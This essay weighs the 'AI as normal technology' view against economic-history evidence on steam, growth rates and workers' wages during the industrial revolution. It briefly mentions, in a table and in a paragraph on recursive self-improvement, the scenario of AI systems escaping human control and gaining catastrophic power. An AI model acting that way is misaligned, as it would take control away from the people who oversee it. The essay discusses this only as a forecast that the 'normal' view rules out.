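The group also agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, no strong AGI, and AI systems unable to "independently discover new science".

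AI exceeded that last expectation within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking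 programs and confirmed it the next day.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether a proof would take several more years. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

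A defender of the joint forecast could point to the word "independently", since Alpöge chose the problem and worked with the model. Mowshowitz discusses in his post how much Alpöge's involvement mattered. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because that makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to decide for themselves what mathematics is worth doing. That would preserve a large role for people, but as patrons or editors. If "independently" means that no human picked the question, then the forecast was never about scientific ability. A defender could also say that mathematics isn't science, since it needs no experiments. That is a better argument, though few readers of the joint essay in 2025 would have thought it excluded mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

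Both camps signed the forecast, so its failure doesn't favour either, but they disagree about what follows from it. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues, writing ten days before Alpöge's announcement, saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A proof in Lean is about as easy to verify as intellectual work gets, so the Riemann hypothesis fits their picture well. They would find it much harder to explain an AI that chose a fruitful new research question and defended it before sceptical experts.

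Mathematics also shows how AI capability can advance before institutions adapt to it. When Aaronson introduced Braverman's essay in December, he shared a survey from three computer scientists about how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that AI proves theorems better than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the capability to come first and the institutional changes later, although the profession saw the need for change very quickly.

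The joint essay's description of AI before strong AGI is outdated in another respect. The authors expected such AI to work mostly as a tool and to be unable to operate on its own for long periods. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group that included Narayanan, examined the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and found many problems with it, including that the "single prompt" Google advertised was thousands of lines long. Even so, they counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. Nobody in the group suggested that strong AGI had arrived. The sensible conclusion is that AI can work alone for long periods and still be normal technology, even though the joint essay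 implied that it might not be.

Other forecasts have not come due, and some may never be very informative. All the authors thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. They also said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. These forecasts are hard to prove wrong because the authors claimed only that the first outcome was possible and that the second would not be very surprising.

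Their median dates for strong AGI are more informative. Kokotajlo gave 2030, Larsen 2033 and Lifland 2035, all later than their April 2025 dates. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* team's expected dates were getting earlier again. The expectation that ordinary life will look familiar in early 2029 has held up so far, at least on the economic figures Thompson cites.

### Later statements and "The missing quadrant"

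As AI improved in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor became more explicit about how much disruption their view allows. In May they replied to Thompson, who had accepted their account of the economy but thought AI's dangers might call for extraordinary government measures. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates two arguments that readers often confuse. Slow adoption explains why jobs won't vanish suddenly, but it doesn't protect against criminals or terrorists, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. Defence against misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

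They illustrated the point with the early internet, when computer worms spread faster than anyone could respond and a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites. Security eventually improved, but they grant that the transition was neither smooth nor painless. They don't expect the AI transition to be smooth "by default" either, and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. This plainly states Manheim's own complaint about transitions, though Manheim would add that the internet was one of the milder cases.

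In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that calling AI normal does not mean it is like "a hammer or a toothbrush". He described it as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He said the normal-technology approach is correct and useful "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. That condition had been a footnote in September 2025 but was now part of his opening summary. He takes the possibility of such a break seriously but is not "losing sleep" over it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

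The condition matters more than it did a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models and moving faster as a result. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without help, and that reaching it is not inevitable. It also warns that this could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

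Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the latest version of the view in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They chart opinions about AI on two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional norms and inertia, that stand between a capable AI and its effects.

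People in one quadrant expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the belief and therefore try to slow AI down. People in the opposite quadrant notice the bottlenecks and want to keep them, and they expect technology to adapt to today's professions and organisations. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they think resistance becomes harmful when its whole aim is to preserve the status quo, as in opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The missing quadrant is for people who take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them.

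In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic might answer that discovering drugs was never the slow part, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

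This shifts the emphasis of the original essay. In 2025 the authors mostly used the bottlenecks to explain why people had time. By late 2026 they also saw the bottlenecks as a problem to solve, and called for "dramatic institutional change". Their four guiding theses don't contain the word "normal". The theses describe institutions as a source of stability in a "turbulent period", but also as in need of serious reform.

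These aims are in some tension, because if slow institutions protect people from sudden change, an organisation that helps institutions move faster will remove part of that protection. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a well-designed reform speeds up the benefits and not the harms, as a quicker but equally careful drug trial would. That may work for drugs, but it is less obvious how to do it for the labour market, where the same event can benefit an employer and harm an employee.

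### What is left for "normal" to exclude

Narayanan and Kapoor have never specified what rate of economic growth would count as normal, but economists have supplied some figures for comparison. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

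The modest path is plainly normal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades, so the extreme path clearly does not qualify. The middle path is harder to classify. It raises output by 8% and cuts cognitive employment by 4% by 2030, which matches what the median American adult in the economists' survey expects. Workers who lost their jobs might not call that normal, but Narayanan and Kapoor probably could, since it falls far short of a world without work.

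The table lists what "normal" still rules out after the clarifications. In the first four rows, an event in the right-hand column would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the policy row, the right-hand column shows what they argue against.

| | What "normal" leaves open | What "normal" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and in the long run the automation of most cognitive tasks | Human labour becoming superfluous; they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
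| Speed | Rapid progress in laboratories, and sudden harm from misuse | Transformation of the whole economy within a few years, or strong AGI in use by about 2035 |
| Predictability | Social effects that nobody foresaw | Reading AI's social effects off its technical capabilities |
| Human control | Exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power, where people use AI to bring them about | AI systems that gain catastrophic power and escape human control (the forecast leaves out military AI) |
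| Policy | Ordinary regulation and far-reaching reform of institutions | Making it the main defence to restrict who can have powerful AI |

Almost everything that made the industrial revolution painful is in the middle column. This is clearest in the row on human control. People controlled the machines throughout the industrial revolution, and some of them used that control to employ children for twelve hours a day. When Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI, they rule out a takeover by machines. They don't predict that most people will have any say in how it is used, and their list of systemic risks suggests that they fear many won't.

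In their clarifications, Narayanan and Kapoor concede the objection from the industrial revolution. They accept that normal technologies have caused violent and destabilising change, and they don't claim that AI will be gentler because it is normal. They are arguing against people who expect superintelligence, and in that dispute "normal" still has a definite and testable meaning. But a worker who wants to know whether the next twenty years will be bearable can infer from the word only that certain disasters are ruled out and that change may be slower.

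Narayanan and Kapoor themselves draw some comfort from the word when they conclude that society can manage AI without drastic measures. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same", and says of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". About a year later, in their reply to Thompson, he and Kapoor were less positive about the American government. They called its efforts to build resilience underwhelming and noted that it had taken no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

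## Was the industrial revolution one technology among others, or a change in the rate of growth?

The industrial revolution was many technologies spreading together, though people who debate the word "normal" tend to list it with electricity and the internet. Steam power is a fairer match for electricity, and economists have measured how much each contributed to growth. The best match for the industrial revolution as a whole may be the adoption of farming, roughly ten thousand years ago. So when someone compares AI to the industrial revolution, it matters a great deal whether they mean the steam engine or the whole upheaval.

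### How growth accounting works

Economists estimate a technology's contribution to growth with a method called growth accounting. It starts from output per worker, which can rise for two reasons. Workers may have more capital, meaning machines, buildings and vehicles. Or they may get more out of the same labour and capital, which economists call growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. In its simplest form, the method is one equation:

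growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third. Suppose that output per worker grows by 2% in a year and capital per worker by 3%. The extra capital accounts for a third of 3%, or one percentage point, and TFP growth is the remaining point. Because TFP growth is measured only as this remainder, it includes better management, workers moving into more productive jobs and errors in the data, as well as better technology.

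Economists isolate one technology's contribution to growth by separating its capital from all other capital. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts did this for steam in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). He calculated that steam horsepower per British worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830. But steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income, so the extra engines added less than 0.02 of a percentage point to annual growth (0.4% of 3.9%).

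Steam also contributed to growth by getting cheaper. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost a textile mill about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Crafts multiplied the saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use in Britain by 1910 and got £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

### Steam, electricity and computing

*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) compares steam in Britain with electricity and information technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment) in the United States.

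| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.37 |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Information technology (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth in British output per worker during most of the period called the industrial revolution. Crafts found, in the finer breakdown of his 2003 paper, that its contribution peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, at least 80 years after Watt's patent, and that about two-thirds of this came from railways. Even after 1830, steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth.

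Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places. Watt's engine needed less than half as much coal as its predecessors for the same power, and the high-pressure engines that spread in the mid-nineteenth century needed less than half as much as Watt's. In 1830, steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. By 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, and farms hardly used it.

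Computing appears to have raised output per worker much faster than steam did. Compounding the figures in the table gives an increase of about 28% from steam in Britain over the eighty years to 1910, and about 41% from information technology in the United States in less than half that time. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, replied that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

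These figures have some weaknesses. The 1920s figure for electricity includes an estimate of what factories gained from being redesigned around electric motors, and without that it falls to 0.14. In 2001 Crafts had put electricity's contribution in that decade at 0.98, more than twice the later figure, because he deliberately aimed high and used a much larger estimate for factory redesign. Statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts reckoned that this adds about 0.2 of a point to computing's contribution. So it is hard to be sure that computing contributed more than electricity, but quite safe to say that steam contributed little before 1830.

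Growth accounting also measures what a technology contributed, rather than what people would have lost without it. Without steam, mill owners would have built more waterwheels. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003), a review of growth accounting studies, cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never built his engine.

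By this measure, steam power is a normal technology, and not the most powerful of the three. But if the steam engine, the most famous machine of the industrial revolution, did so little before 1830, it cannot explain why the period was important.

### Income per head before and after 1800

The case for treating the industrial revolution as more than one technology among others depends on the growth of whole economies over centuries. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed national income year by year from estimates of what people produced. It found that income per head grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. Rich countries grew by closer to 2% a year over much of the twentieth century.

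These small percentages have very different effects over a lifetime. At a steady annual growth rate g, income doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Gain over a 50-year working life | Multiple after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 | 11% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 70 | 64% | 7.3 |
| 2% | 35 | 169% | 52 |

If incomes grow by 0.2% a year, they rise by about a tenth over a farm worker's 50-year career, a gain that one bad harvest could hide. At 2% a year, they almost triple over the same period. Britain's 0.48% implies a doubling every 145 years, so growth was slow by modern standards even in the period that contains the industrial revolution.

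Economic historians used to believe in a sudden take-off. Older estimates put the growth of Britain's total output at 2.7% a year between 1800 and 1830, but Crafts and Woltjer now prefer 1.6%. The older estimates gave far too much weight to cotton, which was growing much faster than the rest of industry. Output per worker grew by 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800, by 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 and by 1.1% from 1830 to 1860. Most of the economy hardly changed at first. Between 1780 and 1860, modernised industries such as cotton made up 29% of the economy but produced 65% of its total factor productivity growth, while housemaids' work changed little.

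The change is also hard to date exactly. Broadberry and colleagues argue in their 2015 book that modern growth built on a persistent upward trend from the Middle Ages. But the earlier growth came in bursts, and one of the strongest was during the Black Death, when income per head rose largely because the population fell so sharply. Broadberry and colleagues acknowledge that records of daily wages suggest long stagnation instead.

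The break is clearer in figures for the whole world. The latest edition of the Maddison Project, a collection of historical income estimates based at the University of Groningen, added 13 countries with figures from before the industrial revolution. The university's announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024), reported pockets of growth before 1820 but found that the world economy accelerated only after that year. World income per head has since risen roughly fifteenfold, or a little over 1% a year. The change took generations, so few people in 1800 could have noticed it, but nothing like it had happened in the previous thousand years.

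### Growth modes, or one long acceleration?

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models world output over the past two million years as three periods of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Hanson measured total output, not income per head. Under farming, most of the extra food fed extra people, so output could double without making a typical family any richer.

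In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson suggested that growth might speed up again in the same way within about 50 years, with output then doubling every one month to four years. Even doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, faster than the extreme path for 2030 in the model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

This is a lot to conclude from two transitions. The output figures for prehistory are also guesses, which Hanson and the economist Brad De Long, whose series he adapted, derived from guesses about population. His 15-year doubling time for the present implies growth of almost 5% a year, but the world economy has recently grown at about 3%. The exact figures don't deserve much trust, though nobody disputes that growth has been far faster under industry than under farming.

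It is less clear that the history divides into separate modes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, discusses Hanson's model in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He accepts that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution, but says the cause could be either a new mode or continuous acceleration. If it was a new mode, another might follow.

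Scott Alexander explored continuous acceleration in a 2019 essay, which he labelled very speculative and credited mostly to a conversation with Paul Christiano. He started from a 1960 paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. In their model, more people have more ideas, the ideas increase the supply of food, and more food supports more people, so each doubling of the population takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, and the population becomes infinite. Von Foerster's equation matched the historical record closely and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date he chose partly as a joke. World population stopped following the curve in 1961.

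Alexander applied the same idea to economic output. On a chart of how long the world economy took to double, the doubling time fell steadily for thousands of years and then stopped falling around 1960. The industrial revolution hardly shows up on the chart. In this account, total output stayed on its old path but began to grow faster than the population could, so for the first time much of the increase went into higher incomes. Later, people in richer countries chose to have smaller families, which broke the loop in which growth led to more people and more people led to more ideas. Investors could still buy more tractors, but this didn't add people who could come up with ideas. Alexander suggested that AI might restart the acceleration, because money could once again buy more researchers.

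He admitted that this involved judging heavily transformed charts by eye and ignoring many outliers. The British figures fit the curve only from about 1650 to 1850. The mechanism is more persuasive than the curve because it gives a reason why growth sped up for so long and then stopped speeding up.

Hanson and Alexander disagree about whether the industrial revolution was a break in the trend, but neither treats electricity or the internet as comparable to it. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, although electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived or spread in that time. These technologies may well have kept growth from slowing, but they didn't multiply its rate as the change from farming to industry did. A list of the industrial revolution, electricity and the internet therefore includes one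 event on a different scale from the other two.

### The meaning of "transformative AI"

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses a term that reflects this difference. In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a threshold based on the AI's impact, regardless of how the AI worked. With terms such as "human-level AI", people can argue about which human abilities a machine has to match, and a system could change the world while lacking several of them. An AI that was bad at running a restaurant might still qualify through its inventions if it could do everything human scientists do.

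A funder also has to decide which problems deserve its money. Computers and electricity changed daily life enormously, but a threshold low enough to include them would have included many other technologies. The comparison with farming and industry limited the term to changes that had happened perhaps twice in human history. Open Philanthropy also published research on whether such a change could happen again, extending the models of von Foerster, Hanson and the economist Michael Kremer.

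In many standard models of the economy, growth speeds up dramatically if machines can replace workers almost completely. At present, a factory that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If the machines could do that work too, more capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital, and so on. Coefficient Giving also gives an argument for people who distrust all such models. Growth has sped up a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to say it can't happen again.

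Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI specifies the size of the change but not its speed or who controls it. AI could therefore be both transformative and normal. Narayanan has called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which would meet this definition, but he expects the change to take decades and to leave people in charge.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar distinction more clearly. He uses "general purpose technology" for things like electricity and the computer, which typically transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places. He thinks AI is beginning to become one, and that it could also become a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaced human workers. Narayanan and Kapoor could have avoided some confusion by using these terms, because "normal"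 covers both.

### Does a slow break count as normal?

The evidence on steam gives Narayanan and Kapoor a good reply to their critics. If no single machine made the industrial revolution, and even the steam engine took 80 years to matter much, the period looks like a long series of normal technologies spreading at their usual pace. Later American growth looks similar. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) found that TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 was spread across many industries, and that neither electricity nor the other "great inventions" produced most of it. They gave more credit to an American system of innovation that allowed new firms and methods to replace old ones. On this view, AI will be one contributor among many, and its effects will build slowly enough for people to anticipate them.

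In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) reasons that because computing brought economic gains much faster than steam, AI may bring them faster still. But he doesn't expect the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether an economy was heading towards unlimited growth and found that most were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and Kishtainy points out that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort crying toddlers.

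Critics can accept all the figures on steam and still object that these slow changes added up to a break in history. A society in which incomes double every 35 years differs from one in which they double every 347, however many inventions it took to get there. In the blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that the singularity, the moment when technology changes human life beyond recognition, was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but unpredictable technological growth and a disorienting change in how people live do describe the nineteenth century rather well.

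The reply also assumes that AI will be one of the many ingredients. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast growth in the short run. People became better at turning knowledge into useful products, and the gains appeared over the following century. Crafts thought AI might do the same by making research more productive, in which case it could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. If so, AI resembles the new method of invention more than it resembles the steam engine. An AI that designs better engines, drugs and crops could speed up growth without automating services such as haircuts, although people would still have to build and test what it designed.

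I would be easy to overstate this.

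## How did industrialisation treat the people who lived through it?

An economy's growth rate does not show who received the extra income. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

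Allen thinks growth itself caused the pause. New technology raised the demand for capital, because each new industrial job needed a house, a street and a drain in a growing town as well as a machine. Employers could not easily replace capital with workers. In Allen's model, a 10% change in the relative cost of labour and capital changed the ratio in which firms used them by only about 2%. So capital was scarce, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth.

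The high profits eventually ended the pause. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, around the time Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto*, there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to keep up with productivity.

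If Allen is right, the lost decades were part of how Britain industrialised rather than bad luck. But his conclusion depends on property owners doing all the saving. A government that taxed profits and built the houses and drains itself might have paid for the same growth with less inequality, but Britain had no such government in 1820.

### How much did real wages rise?

Economists agree that industrialisation eventually made ordinary people much richer, but they disagree about when living standards began to improve. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier. Both sides have to rely on patchy records to estimate what people earned, what they paid for food and rent, and how regularly they worked.

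Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson gave the optimists their most influential figures in 1983, when they estimated that blue-collar workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851. Charles Feinstein replied in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) with new estimates of earnings and prices, and adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants in a family, and the costs of living in a town. He estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

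Gregory Clark then revived the optimistic view with a new price index, and argued that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did. Most wage series start from a day's pay, but nobody knows how many days a year a labourer worked, so Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of men on annual contracts instead. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists the rival estimates for the period that Allen used.

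| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Clark | 46.5% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Feinstein | 12% |

In an earlier paper, *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared Clark's price index with Feinstein's. He thought that some of Clark's changes improved the index but that many made it worse. His own index, which combined the best parts of both, was much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts also saw no good reason to prefer the wage figures of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. The pessimists' case seems stronger, but the estimates vary too widely to rely heavily on the 12% figure.

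Crafts also corrected the other half of Allen's comparison. By the method Allen used, output per worker rose by 39%, rather than 46%. More importantly, Crafts disputed the claim that workers' share of national income fell. That share follows from a simple relationship:

labour's share of income = real wage ÷ output per worker

On Allen's headline figures, real wages grew by a factor of 1.12 and output per worker by 1.46, which would mean that labour's share of income fell by almost a quarter (1.12/1.46 ≈ 0.77). Crafts objected that this calculation uses the wrong real wage. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, such as bread, but labour's share depends on the prices of what the economy produces, which included a lot of cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper and was often exported.

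Using those prices, Crafts found that wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840 and output per worker by 43.9%. Labour's share hardly changed, slipping from 61% to 59%. Profits took a much larger share of national income by 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landowners' rents.

This is a serious problem for Allen's explanation, in which income moves from workers to capitalists. It matters less to the question of how workers lived, because even on the figures Crafts used, what an average worker could buy rose by only 11.6% in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts attributed this to slow growth. Output per worker rose by only 15.9% over the same period, so there was little to share out. He concluded that economists who want a precedent for rapid automation at workers' expense "must look elsewhere". If so, the period before 1830 is a poor guide to how a technology that raises productivity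 quickly would affect wages.

### Towns, heights and hours

Wages leave out much of what made the period miserable. The population of Manchester tripled between 1801 and 1841, from 75,000 to 235,000. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite parts of the city where 7,095 people shared 33 privies. A Bank of England presentation on technology and work gives the historian Robert Woods's estimates of life expectancy at birth, in years:

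| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

These averages are low mainly because so many children died, and an adult in a large town could expect to live well past 33. Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national figure barely moved in fifty years because so many more people were living in the towns. Towns had been deadly long before the factories, and life expectancy in London was only about 20 in the 1750s. Industrialisation brought millions more people into such towns.

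Adult height roughly reflects childhood conditions, since hunger and disease stunt growth. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the records of military recruits and found that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before them. This fits the pessimists' account, but recruits may not represent all men. If civilian wages were rising, tall and healthy men had better alternatives to enlisting, and the average recruit could have become shorter even if the average man did not.

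People also worked longer. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth studied court witnesses' accounts of what they were doing when a crime occurred, and concluded that the working year lengthened between 1760 and 1830, largely because people gave up holidays. Allen acknowledges that he did not adjust for this. Some of the growth in output per worker may therefore have come from extra hours, and pay per hour may have risen even less than pay per year.

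Child labour was common before industrialisation, but it seems to have intensified during it. For *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), Humphries read more than 600 working-class men's autobiographies. She found that boys typically started work at around ten during the industrial revolution, younger than before or after it.

Most of these children and adults did not work in factories. According to Crafts, textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries most closely associated with the industrial revolution, employed only 13.4% of British workers in 1851. Well under half of the population had an occupation, so these industries employed less than 7% of all Britons. Manheim's figure of over a third for 1840 was therefore at least five times too high. It is closer to the share of *workers* who made things of any kind, including shoemakers and tailors.

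### The handloom weavers

Machines brought prosperity to handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home or in small workshops, and later ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so more weavers were needed. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, and thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. In the good years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

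Pay fell steeply after that. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson trace the decline mainly through a wage series that George Wood compiled in 1910. The series gives pay in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | almost none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 75d | at least 100,000 by 1833 |

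In 1806 a weaver earned twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory. By 1820 the weaver earned a fifth less than the factory worker, whose pay had hardly changed. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers had reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning for help, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

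The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the collapse in handloom weavers' pay, can't be the whole explanation. Pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when there was only one power loom for every 17 handloom weavers. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Meanwhile, the number of weavers had grown by 56,000 in a trade that almost anyone could enter, which must have pushed down pay as well. The power loom's advantage became overwhelming in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade, a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two.

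The weavers responded by working longer hours, up to 16 a day for six days a week by the 1830s. Some stayed because they hated the idea of factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. Spinning was already mechanised, and the cotton factories did not expand fast enough to take them until the 1820s. The decline took about 45 years, from the peak in pay in 1805 to 1850, when only 43,000 handloom weavers were left. A boy who learned the trade at 14 in 1805 would have been 59 in 1850.

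The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed his mind, although they admit that no one has found when this happened.

They explain his mistake by separating average productivity from marginal productivity, which is what one extra worker adds. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one attendant. Output per worker goes up, but the shop has no use for the other three people. Employers pay for what an extra worker adds, so wages can fall while average productivity rises. Automation raises wages when it creates enough work elsewhere, as spinning machines did for the weavers, or when it creates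 new kinds of job. Acemoglu and Johnson think it rarely created new kinds of job in Britain until the railways.

They add that workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together.

### Would people have been worse off without industry?

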